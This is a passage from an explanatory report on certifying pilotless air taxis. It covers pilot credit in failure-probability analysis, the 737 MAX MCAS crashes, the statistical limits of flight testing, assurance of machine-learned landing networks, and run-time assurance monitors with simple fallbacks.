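Some rules assign tasks to the pilot. Under the powered-lift guidance, an aircraft that loses the thrust it needs must be able to make a controlled emergency landing, and the design must let the pilot choose the direction and touchdown area. That choice will matter on many air taxis because the FAA lets developers certify to a basic standard of "essential performance", under which an aircraft with a serious loss of thrust is not guaranteed to be able to climb and is assumed to land where it can. An earlier draft would have held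 passenger aircraft to a higher standard, under which they could fly on to a planned site, but the final guidance does not, as FLYING reported. If a pilotless aircraft certified to the basic standard had a serious loss of thrust over a city, it would have to find its own emergency landing place.

A pilot's choice of where to steer can also protect people on the ground. ANAC found that deaths on the ground made up about 2% of deaths in the small-aircraft accidents it studied, and it gives the pilot's ability to head for a less dangerous area as one possible reason for the low share.

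### A worked example

Suppose the software that controls an air taxi's descent makes a dangerous error once in a million flight hours. A pilot on board notices and recovers on 999 occasions out of 1,000. An accident requires both failures:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

With a pilot aboard, the aircraft meets the strictest limit, 10⁻⁹, even though its software fails a thousand times more often than that limit allows. Without the pilot, the descent function has to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. Under a rule like the one for large aeroplanes, it also needs a second channel or some other protection, because there is no longer a pilot to prevent a single failure from being catastrophic.

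The result depends on the assumed rate at which pilots fail to recover. If they fail once in 100 times, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. Multiplying the two rates is also valid only if the failures are independent. They aren't independent if the fault that makes the software fail also fills the cockpit with false warnings, which make the pilot's job harder.

Regulators accept this arithmetic for equipment. The FAA's example combines a hidden fault present one time in 1,000 with a second failure at 10⁻⁶ per hour, which again gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators do not normally apply the arithmetic to people, because the FAA considers it infeasible at present to put a probability on crew error. If reviewers decide that pilots can recognise a fault and respond without excessive workload, the analysis treats the response as successful.

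In practice, a developer gets either full credit for the pilot or none, so removing the pilot can make the requirement much stricter. A fault that counts as major because the crew will handle it has a probability limit of 10⁻⁵. If the same fault would destroy an aircraft with no crew, the limit becomes 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times stricter, and the assurance level rises from C to A.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

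Wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too high an angle.

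The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's reasoning about unintended MCAS activation. Boeing had classed such activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement, pull back on the control column, use trim to remove the extra force and, if the problem continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In the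 simulator, Boeing's pilots tested the stabiliser movement but not a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would also set off the stall warning and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude.

Boeing had some evidence that a slow response could be fatal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. The usual assumption in certification was that pilots would respond in about four seconds. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic for an ordinary crew, the rule on single failures would have prohibited MCAS from relying on one sensor.

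On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew encountered the fault on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), mechanics had just fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut electric power to the stabiliser and reached Jakarta safely. Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

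The FAA ordered airlines to tell crews about the runaway-stabiliser procedure. It also estimated the remaining risk, this time including a figure for how often pilots would respond correctly. The House committee found that the agency's analysis assumed 99 crews in 100 would do so and still predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software unchanged. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

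Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off thrust, and the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel. Flight data indicate that they restored electric power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Indonesian investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions, but also maintenance, the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals, and how the Lion Air crew worked together. Ethiopia's Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) blamed the repeated MCAS commands for the second crash, while the NTSB objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's handling of thrust and speed. This disagreement affects how much blame the pilots deserve, but the safety case was flawed either way because it depended on ordinary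 crews responding well to a confusing emergency.

Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, the FAA required software that compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and cannot overpower the pilot's control column. Congress also changed certification law, so in its 2024 guidance the FAA asks applicants to document failure modes and the pilot response times they assume.

The Lion Air and Ethiopian accidents can support arguments for or against removing pilots. The second Lion Air crew and the Ethiopian crew could not save their aircraft. The first Lion Air crew saved theirs by using a switch that no automatic system would have operated. A pilotless aircraft with the same software and sensor would have crashed on that first flight. But its developer could not have assumed a crew response, and would have had to treat the false reading as potentially catastrophic from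 the start.

### Why flying hours cannot prove the target

The FAA requires flight testing as well as this analysis. For powered-lift aircraft, it expects at least 300 hours of function and reliability testing as a baseline, though developers may replace part of this with representative bench tests. This much testing reveals common faults but proves almost nothing about very rare ones, so it cannot replace the analysis.

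Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some value, a tester looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T

After 300 hours without a failure, the tester can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or one per 100 hours. To claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. The next table converts these hours into years for a fleet of 1,000 air taxis that each fly 2,000 hours a year, a busy but plausible schedule.

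| Hours without a failure | 95% upper bound per hour | Time for 1,000 air taxis |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10⁻² | Less than two hours |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 years |
| 300 million | 10⁻⁸ | 150 years |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1,500 years |

That last row equals 1.5 million aircraft-years. Even if 30,000 airliners, roughly the world's fleet, each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need more than 33 years to accumulate the hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the design and conditions stay the same, but a developer will update the software many times and may add routes.

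A 2008 accident on a Qantas Airbus A330 shows how long a design flaw can stay hidden. Bad data from one unit led the flight control computers to pitch the aircraft down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) found that this was the only known case of the flaw causing a pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Even if those hours had passed without a failure, they would have supported an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

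Developers therefore calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. They can measure the failure rate of a motor controller that fails once in 100,000 hours, then calculate how often two controllers would fail together. Two independent channels that each fail at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour would both fail in the same hour with a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared sensor, the combined rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the target of 10⁻⁹.

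Two copies of the same software share every programming mistake, so the developer cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail. This is why assurance levels matter so much and why a separate monitor with a simpler fallback is attractive. A machine-learned function is even harder to assure, because reviewers cannot check it by reading its code.

The FAA does not accept a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also asks developers for extra caution in the analysis or design when they cannot validate critical data or assumptions. Flying hours can disprove a safety case far more easily than prove one.

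### Would fewer pilots mean fewer accidents?

Supporters of autonomy argue that these demands overlook the accidents pilots cause. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., 2019), a NASA paper, cites figures showing that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. ANAC found that piloting mistakes, poor judgement, operations and weather together outweigh system failures in its accident data. Fatigue and alcohol don't impair software, and it can apply the same landing limits every time. The FAA credits automation with reducing mid-air collisions, loss of control and flights into terrain.

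Accident records leave out the accidents pilots prevent, because nobody investigates a flight that lands safely. Holbrook and colleagues cite cockpit observations in which crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. At that rate, crews worldwide would have dealt with malfunctions on nearly 49 million jet flights over ten years, compared with roughly 310 accidents that involved human error.

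Both sets of figures have limits. "Human error" covers mechanics and controllers as well as pilots, and a pilot's mistake can be part of an accident without being its main cause. Some pilot errors are also responses to confusing automation, as on the MAX. Most of the 49 million malfunctions were probably minor, and automatic systems could have handled many. So the ratio of about 157,000 malfunctions to each accident does not mean that pilots saved 157,000 aircraft for every one they lost.

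Whether removing pilots makes flying safer depends on how often they rescue flights that would otherwise have ended in a fatal accident. If the fatal accident rate is 4 per million flight hours, within the range ANAC found for small commercial aircraft, and pilots cause three-quarters of those accidents, removing pilots would prevent 3 fatal accidents per million hours. But if pilots also make rescues that the automation could not match, at a rate of more than 3 per million hours (about one every 330,000 hours), removing them would make flying more dangerous, even before counting any new faults that the automation introduces.

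Nobody has a reliable count of such rescues. Famous cases, such as the landing of US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines, show that they happen but not how often. On the Qantas A330, the crew regained control after each dive and diverted to a nearby airfield, so an accident that could have killed 315 people does not appear in fatal accident statistics.

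ANAC expects software that prevents dangerous manoeuvres and reduces workload to bring a net safety benefit on eVTOLs, but it was assessing aircraft with a pilot on board, so its case for automation does not settle how removing the pilot changes the safety case. On those aircraft, the pilot can still deal with the unexpected while the software prevents common mistakes. A pilotless aircraft has to improve on that combination, which is harder than improving on a pilot flying by hand.

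Piloted air taxis and automated cargo aircraft with safety pilots could supply some of the missing data. Their operators could record each time a pilot intervened, then replay the situation in a simulator to see what the automation would have done alone. A few million flight hours would not prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but they could show whether dangerous situations that only the pilot resolved occur closer to once in 10,000 hours or once in a million.

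## How could a machine-learned function be shown to be safe enough?

Counting how often pilots step in shows how well automation works in service, but a regulator has to judge the software before it carries passengers. For hand-written software, the regulator relies on evidence of how carefully the developer specified, wrote and tested the code. Much of that evidence is of little use when the function is machine-learned.

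In vision-based landing, for example, a camera photographs the ground ahead and a neural network calculates where the runway or landing pad is. The network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values.

### Evidence for hand-written software

Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, which the FAA and EASA accept. They start with what the function has to do, break this down into detailed requirements, and write code for each one. Suppose an air taxi must abandon a landing if it is more than 2 metres off the centre of the pad at a height of 10 metres. A programmer can write this as a comparison between two numbers, followed by a command to climb. A reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines of code and back.

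Testers then write tests from the requirement, for example with offsets of 1.9 and 2.1 metres. While the tests run, a tool records structural coverage, meaning which parts of the program the tests use. If some lines never run, either the tests have missed a requirement or the program contains something that nobody asked for. Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct, because every line could still run if the programmer typed 20 metres instead of 2. But the test at 2.1 metres would fail, and the tester knows where to look because the code's behaviour changes in only a few places.

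### Why one photograph can cover a whole network

A landing network takes the brightness of each pixel as input. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers to the next layer, until the last layer produces a position. The computer performs the same operations on every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. A photograph of a sunny runway, or even of a car park, would achieve this without showing how the network performs in haze.

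Tracing requirements is also difficult. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that designers cannot derive detailed requirements for a learned function, because the trained network takes the place of those requirements. A reviewer can trace a requirement such as "find the landing pad" to the network, but not to the weights that meet it. Failure analysis is harder too, because engineers may be unable to identify a network's odd behaviour in advance.

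The usual methods can still show that the program and chip running the network do the arithmetic correctly. If the network's weights are fixed, it also always gives the same position for the same image. But the developer has no way to know what position it will give for images that nobody has tried.

### EASA's learning assurance process

EASA's solution is learning assurance, which adds evidence about a machine-learned function's data, training and testing to the ordinary software evidence. EASA and the company Daedalean say they worked on the idea together in two projects, the second from July 2020 to May 2021. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published later, includes visual landing guidance as one of its worked examples.

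Engineers often draw aircraft development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests check each level up the right side. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For vision-based landing, the developer would go through six steps.

Showing that a machine-learned function is safe enough begins with defining its operational design domain. "Daylight, at least three miles of visibility" might be enough for a pilot, but a camera is also affected by the angle of the sun, dirt on the lens, vibration and worn paint on the landing pad. Low sun in the lens and a cloudy noon are both daylight but produce very different images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center, applied a framework for this step to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting domain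 was more detailed than others that engineers had defined for the same use.

Next, the developer sets requirements for the data, including how complete and accurate they must be and how to check the labels. Suppose the developer distinguishes five sun positions, four kinds of weather, six pad surfaces, five approach angles and three degrees of paint wear. Taking 100 images of each of the 1,800 combinations would require 180,000 images. A large collection can still have no images of worn paint in low sun. If a surveying mistake shifts every pad position in the labels by a metre, the network will learn that error, and tests that use labels with the same error will not detect it.

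The developer divides the data into a training set for adjusting the network's weights, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set held back until the end. Training takes place on the ground, on powerful computers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires the developer to document how it produced each version, from raw data to finished network, so that an auditor can trace an anomaly to its cause. If the developer wants credit for the training process, it must also qualify the tools. EASA would prefer it to rely on evidence about the finished network.

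The developer then verifies the network by measuring its performance on independent data, checking what happens when images are noisy or tilted, and calculating a limit on how much worse it might do on new images than on the test set. EASA also asks for explanations that suit an engineer. One method produces a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the result, which might reveal that the network relies on a bright fence beside the pad to find it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the results of a research project on whether data are representative, how well networks generalise and how robust they are. The project identified some usable methods and proposed a practical pipeline for the W-shaped process.

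The developer then has to move the network to the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the computers used for training. The developer may round the weights to save memory, and small changes in thousands of weights can add up. EASA requires evidence that the conversion has not degraded the network's behaviour. The developer can check this by running the same test images on a training computer and the aircraft's computer and comparing the positions. If the developer later replaces the aircraft's computer, it has to work out which evidence it must produce again.

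The last step is integration with the rest of the aircraft. If an air taxi is approaching at 60 knots, a position that arrives half a second late is off by about 15 metres, even if it was perfectly accurate when measured. Engineers have to test the camera, network, flight controls and other sensors together. EASA also expects the aircraft to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations.

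A developer who follows these steps carefully will find many mistakes, but still has to check whether the network fails rarely enough. The simplest way to investigate this is to test the network on a very large number of images.

### How many test images are enough?

Suppose the developer has finished training and fixed the network. On each test image the network passes if its position is within 2 metres of the truth and fails otherwise. The tester wants the measured failure rate to be within a margin ε of the true rate, and will accept a small probability δ that it is not. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a larger gap after n independent images:

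chance of a gap larger than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of images needed:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a margin of one in 10,000 (ε = 10⁻⁴):

n = ln(40) / (2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 184 million images

Because the formula squares the margin, making it ten times narrower takes 100 times as many images.

This formula is cautious because it holds for any failure rate, even 50%. If the network passes all n tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, as it is for flying hours without a failure. So 30,000 independent images without a failure support a rate below 10⁻⁴, and one failure raises the number of images required to about 47,000. But a developer cannot count on a landing network making almost no mistakes on tens of thousands of difficult images.

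Both calculations apply only to one fixed network and to images that played no part in choosing it. If the developer tries 100 networks on the same test set and keeps the best, that network may have scored well because it happened to suit those images. Allowing for all 100 networks raises the result of the first calculation from 184 million images to about 415 million. If the developer retrains the network after looking at its mistakes on the test set, the developer needs a new test set.

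Real flight images aren't independent either. A camera that takes ten pictures a second during the last minute of an approach produces 600 images of the same pad, in the same light and through the same dirty lens. If low sun makes the network fail on one image, the network will probably fail on the next. Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images in each cluster and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With 600 images per cluster and a ρ of 0.5, each image counts as about 1/300 of an independent one, so the tester would need about 55 billion images from 92 million approaches.

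Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions in which the aircraft collected its images. If every approach was to a dry pad, the result would not apply in snow.

A failure rate per image must also be converted to a rate per flight hour before it can be compared with the safety limit. An air taxi that makes four landings an hour would process 2,400 images in that time, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per image would mean a wrong position about once every four hours. Most of these errors would be harmless if the system rejects positions that suddenly jump. But if any wrong position could cause a crash, meeting the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ per image, and the tester would need some 7 trillion independent images without a failure. Filtering the positions relaxes this requirement by an amount that depends on whether wrong positions occur singly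 or in long runs, so the developer needs evidence about that too.

### Proofs about collision avoidance

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester would think of trying. Collision avoidance was an early success for this method. According to the FAA, ACAS X, the latest family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning. ACAS Xu, a version for uncrewed aircraft, stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, inconveniently large for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes.

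In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published a tool called Reluplex that could prove statements about these networks. Each network has five inputs, which give the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, which score the possible advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The team checked ten properties, including that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

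In these networks, each neuron outputs either zero or a simple sum. If the choice were fixed for every neuron, a tool could check the whole network with ordinary algebra. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Reluplex ruled out large groups of combinations that could not occur for the inputs in question, and split the problem into cases only where it had to. It proved some of the properties, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on a few. The counterexamples gave the developers exact situations to correct.

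Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and by 2025 an annual competition for these tools also included image networks with millions. However, the proofs for these larger networks usually cover much narrower claims, for example that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% does not alter the result for one particular photograph.

Mathematical proof has a serious limitation for vision-based landing. An engineer can describe every encounter with another aircraft within two miles by setting ranges for five numbers, but nobody has a comparable description of every image of a landing pad in haze. Haze changes most pixels by more than 1%, and a parked lorry changes some of them completely. A developer could prove that the network is stable under smaller changes to each of 10,000 photographs and still know little about the images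 in between. Proof is therefore better suited to functions with a few well-defined inputs, such as choosing a manoeuvre once other equipment has located the traffic.

### A runway network by day and by night

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a vision system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The system's network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The FAA sponsored the work, and most of the team came from GE Aerospace.

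The team used public data and networks from earlier researchers, who had collected the images in a flight simulator. A simulated Cessna Caravan, the type that Reliable Robotics and Joby have automated for cargo, moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport while a camera on its right wing took one picture a second. The researchers removed the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels to keep the network small enough for a verification tool to analyse. The network has about 2,300 weights, far fewer than an ACAS Xu network from 2017.

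The earlier researchers trained one network for each of four conditions, with about 45,000 images each, and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. They kept 26,396 images for testing. The table gives each network's average squared error, where lower is better. This error combines position and heading, so it cannot be converted into metres.

| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under cloud | Tested at night |
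|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on morning images did well in all three daytime conditions, but its night error was about 45 times its morning error. Tests using only daytime images would not have revealed this. A network trained on all four conditions did much better. It even had a lower night error than the network trained only on night images, though that error was still four to six times its error in the other conditions.

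The experiment shows how much the choice of data matters, but it is weak evidence about real landings. All the images came from one simulated runway. Pictures taken a second apart resemble each other, so the 26,396 test images are not independent. Even if they were, Hoeffding's formula would give a pass rate only to within about 0.8 percentage points. An average error also doesn't show the rare large mistakes that could take an aircraft off the runway.

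### An argument for the strictest level

Paul and colleagues then asked what a developer would have to argue if such a system needed development assurance level A. Their hypothetical aircraft has a camera on the nose and one on each wing, and each camera feeds its own neural network. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike those in that network's training data. If all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row, the flight management system announces a failure.

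The argument uses a framework called Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA have been considering as an alternative to the usual software evidence. A developer has to establish three things:

- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements in the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- Innocuity: nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect.

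Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find code that no requirement calls for and ask the developer to remove it, but a network has no separable part to remove. The team instead asks the developer to list every way the network could contribute to an accident, and to deal with each one through a requirement on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. They concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list is complete for a system that operates in the real world and whose behaviour is not fully predictable.

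The imagined aircraft has two further problems. If the developer trains all three networks on the same images, a misleading tyre mark may cause them all to make the same mistake. Their estimates would then agree, so the flight management system would give no warning. The second problem arises when the filter rejects an unfamiliar image, because this prevents a wrong estimate but leaves the aircraft without one. The team classed both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so an aircraft that has just touched down needs some other way to stay on the runway.

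The framework specifies what the developer has to show but does not provide the evidence. It is still useful because it links a statistic, such as the error at night, to a particular accident and to the equipment that might prevent it.

An earlier FAA-funded project reached a similar view. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviewed existing verification methods and run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the function in flight. It called for better ways to manage the uncertainty in machine-learned models, and for new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The project ended in September 2024, so its assessment of the methods was nearly two years old when the report was published in June 2026.

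### Systems that are fixed and systems that keep learning

The FAA published its AI roadmap in August 2024. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, says EASA's earlier work helped shape it. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods and sets no certification rules. The FAA wants to keep its existing safety requirements wherever they work, start with functions whose failure would do little harm, and use that experience to develop methods for more critical ones.

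An important distinction is between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system finishes training before it enters service, and its weights then stay the same. A learning system changes its own weights while it operates. The developer of a learned system can use images collected in flight to train an improved version, but has to provide safety evidence for that version before installing it.

Suppose 1,000 air taxis start with the same landing network and each continues to learn. After a month there could be 1,000 different networks, none identical to the one the regulator approved. An aircraft that flies mainly to one sunny rooftop might get better at landing there but worse at landing in rain. The test-set calculation would no longer apply, because it assumes a fixed network. The developer would need evidence that the learning process can never produce a dangerous network, which is much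 harder to obtain than evidence about one network. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic and says they may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification or active monitoring.

A disadvantage of fixed systems is that if a city repaints its landing pads, the network will keep making the same mistakes until the developer has trained, tested and installed a replacement. The FAA therefore wants the work required for an update to be proportionate to the update's risk, so that developers can correct problems quickly. For a landing function, a known fault is still easier to manage than unexamined changes, because the operator can stop flying to the repainted pads in the meantime.

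In 2024, the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for safety-critical learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It expected systems that keep learning to remain in the research stage for more than three years.

Meanwhile, the FAA has been learning from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The two sides agreed on a means of compliance for the network, which is an important precedent. But the function was at level D, and a pilot could ignore a poor recommendation, a protection that a landing function lacks when nobody is on board.

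### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

Case-by-case agreements are slow, and a developer who negotiates one with the FAA may have to start again with EASA. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee to write a common standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The standard would add a process for machine learning between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware.

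The committee has found agreement difficult. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee plans to publish supporting material in mid-2027, along with a report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

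Publishing the draft from SAE International and EUROCAE would not settle the case of a pilotless landing. As the two organizations described it, the first issue covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to assurance level C. It applies to aircraft without a crew, but a developer cannot use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The second issue of EASA's concept paper had a similar restriction. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially ruling out machine learning in items at level A or B, and report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for those levels either. EASA says it considers more techniques in its 2026 draft, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts.

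EASA was mainly concerned that the standard would arrive too late for the agency's own rulemaking. The FAA objected that the standard concentrates on how a developer builds a network, with too little on how the finished network behaves. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for measurable characteristics, including precision, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small changes and the completeness of the data.

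The FAA's objection is strong. The runway networks came from the same kind of training process, yet their errors at night differed by a factor of more than six. A reviewer who checked only that the developer had followed the process would have missed the difference. But measurements alone cannot show that a network meets a limit such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A landing network needs evidence about both its training process and its measured performance, and no regulator has yet said how much of either would be enough at level A.

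A developer who wants to use machine learning on a pilotless aircraft could confine it to less critical jobs, such as recommending a cruising altitude. The developer could also negotiate case by case what evidence a landing network needs, or design the aircraft so that a wrong position from the network cannot by itself cause a crash. That last option would require showing that other equipment can detect the mistake and still land the aircraft, because EASA does not allow a lower assurance level for the network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

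## Can a simpler system take over when an automated function fails?

An aircraft can use a function that nobody has fully verified if a simpler system monitors it and can take over in time. This is called run-time assurance. For a landing network, the developer has to prove that a monitor will detect dangerous mistakes and that a simple fallback will keep the aircraft safe, instead of proving that the network will never make such mistakes.

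Engineers paired complex controllers with simpler ones before they applied the idea to machine learning. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

### The parts and their assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269) describes the architecture. The 2021 edition replaced one from 2017 and is still active. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit crewed ones. The monitored part is the "complex function", meaning anything that has not gone through accepted design assurance. It could be a neural network, commercial software without its source code, or even a human pilot.

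| Part | Job | On the sample flight |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job in normal flight | Finds the light aeroplane and chooses a turn |
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and fallback use them | Rejects a heading of 400 degrees |
| Monitor | Works out whether the aircraft is about to break a limit | Calculates how close the two aircraft will pass |
| Switch | Connects exactly one source of commands | Disconnects the complex function and connects the fallback |
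| Fallback (ASTM's "recovery function") | Keeps the aircraft within the limit | Flies a fixed turn |

Every part except the complex function needs high assurance. ASTM bases the required level on the harm that a failure of the complex function could cause. On the sample flight, failing to detect another aeroplane could kill everyone on board, so the other four parts would probably need level A.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains why building the monitor into the complex function defeats the monitor's purpose, even though the two could then share data and computing power. The developer would have to either lower the monitor to the function's assurance level or raise the whole function to the monitor's. The developer also needs evidence that no failure of the AI can disable the monitor, which could happen if the AI overloaded a processor they share.

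The protection applies only where both the monitor and the fallback work. If the monitor can detect traffic at any height but engineers have verified the fallback turn only above 300 feet, the protection does not cover the last part of every landing.

Run-time assurance makes updates easier because the developer can retrain a network, for example to recognise repainted landing pads, without verifying the monitor and fallback again. ASTM warns developers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. Following ASTM's F3269 standard does not guarantee approval, and when ASTM wrote the current edition, regulators had no accepted guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions.

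### How early the monitor must act

The figures in this example are illustrative. The air taxi is cruising at 120 knots when the light aeroplane approaches from the side at 100 knots. They are on a collision course at right angles, so the distance between them shrinks by about 80 metres every second. The developer requires the two aircraft to always stay at least 150 metres apart.

The monitor uses its own radar to measure the aeroplane's distance, direction and speed. Several times a second, it calculates how close the two aircraft will pass if neither turns, and whether the fallback turn would still keep them 150 metres apart.

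The monitor must act before the gap between the aircraft shrinks to nearly 150 metres. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) separates situations that break no limit now from those in which the system can still avoid breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but cannot stop in time. Similarly, the air taxi and the aeroplane are still 400 metres apart five seconds before a collision, but by then no ordinary turn could keep them at least 150 metres apart.

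The developer therefore works backwards from the collision:

- 2 seconds for the radar's estimate to settle
- 1 second for the monitor to decide and the switch to act
- 10 seconds to roll into a 30-degree bank and turn far enough
- 5 seconds of margin for gusts, measurement errors or a move by the other pilot

The monitor has to act 18 seconds before the aircraft would collide, when they are about 1.4 kilometres apart. If the other aircraft came head-on at 200 knots, the highest speed in the function's operational design domain, they would be about 3 kilometres apart at that point. Before the monitor acts, the complex function has time to make a gentler turn.

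If the monitor acted much earlier, such as a minute ahead, it would cause more false alarms, turning the air taxi away from many aeroplanes that would have passed safely. If the radar's estimate of the aeroplane's heading is wrong by five degrees, the predicted position is off by about 80 metres after 18 seconds and 270 metres after a minute. ASTM recommends that developers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback.

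Each false alarm uses battery energy and may turn the air taxi towards other traffic. If each of 1,000 air taxis flew 2,000 hours a year, with one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours, the fleet would make 2,000 unnecessary turns annually. If one such turn in 100,000 ended in a crash, false alarms alone would cause 10⁻⁸ crashes per flight hour, ten times the strictest limit for a catastrophic failure.

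### How much risk remains

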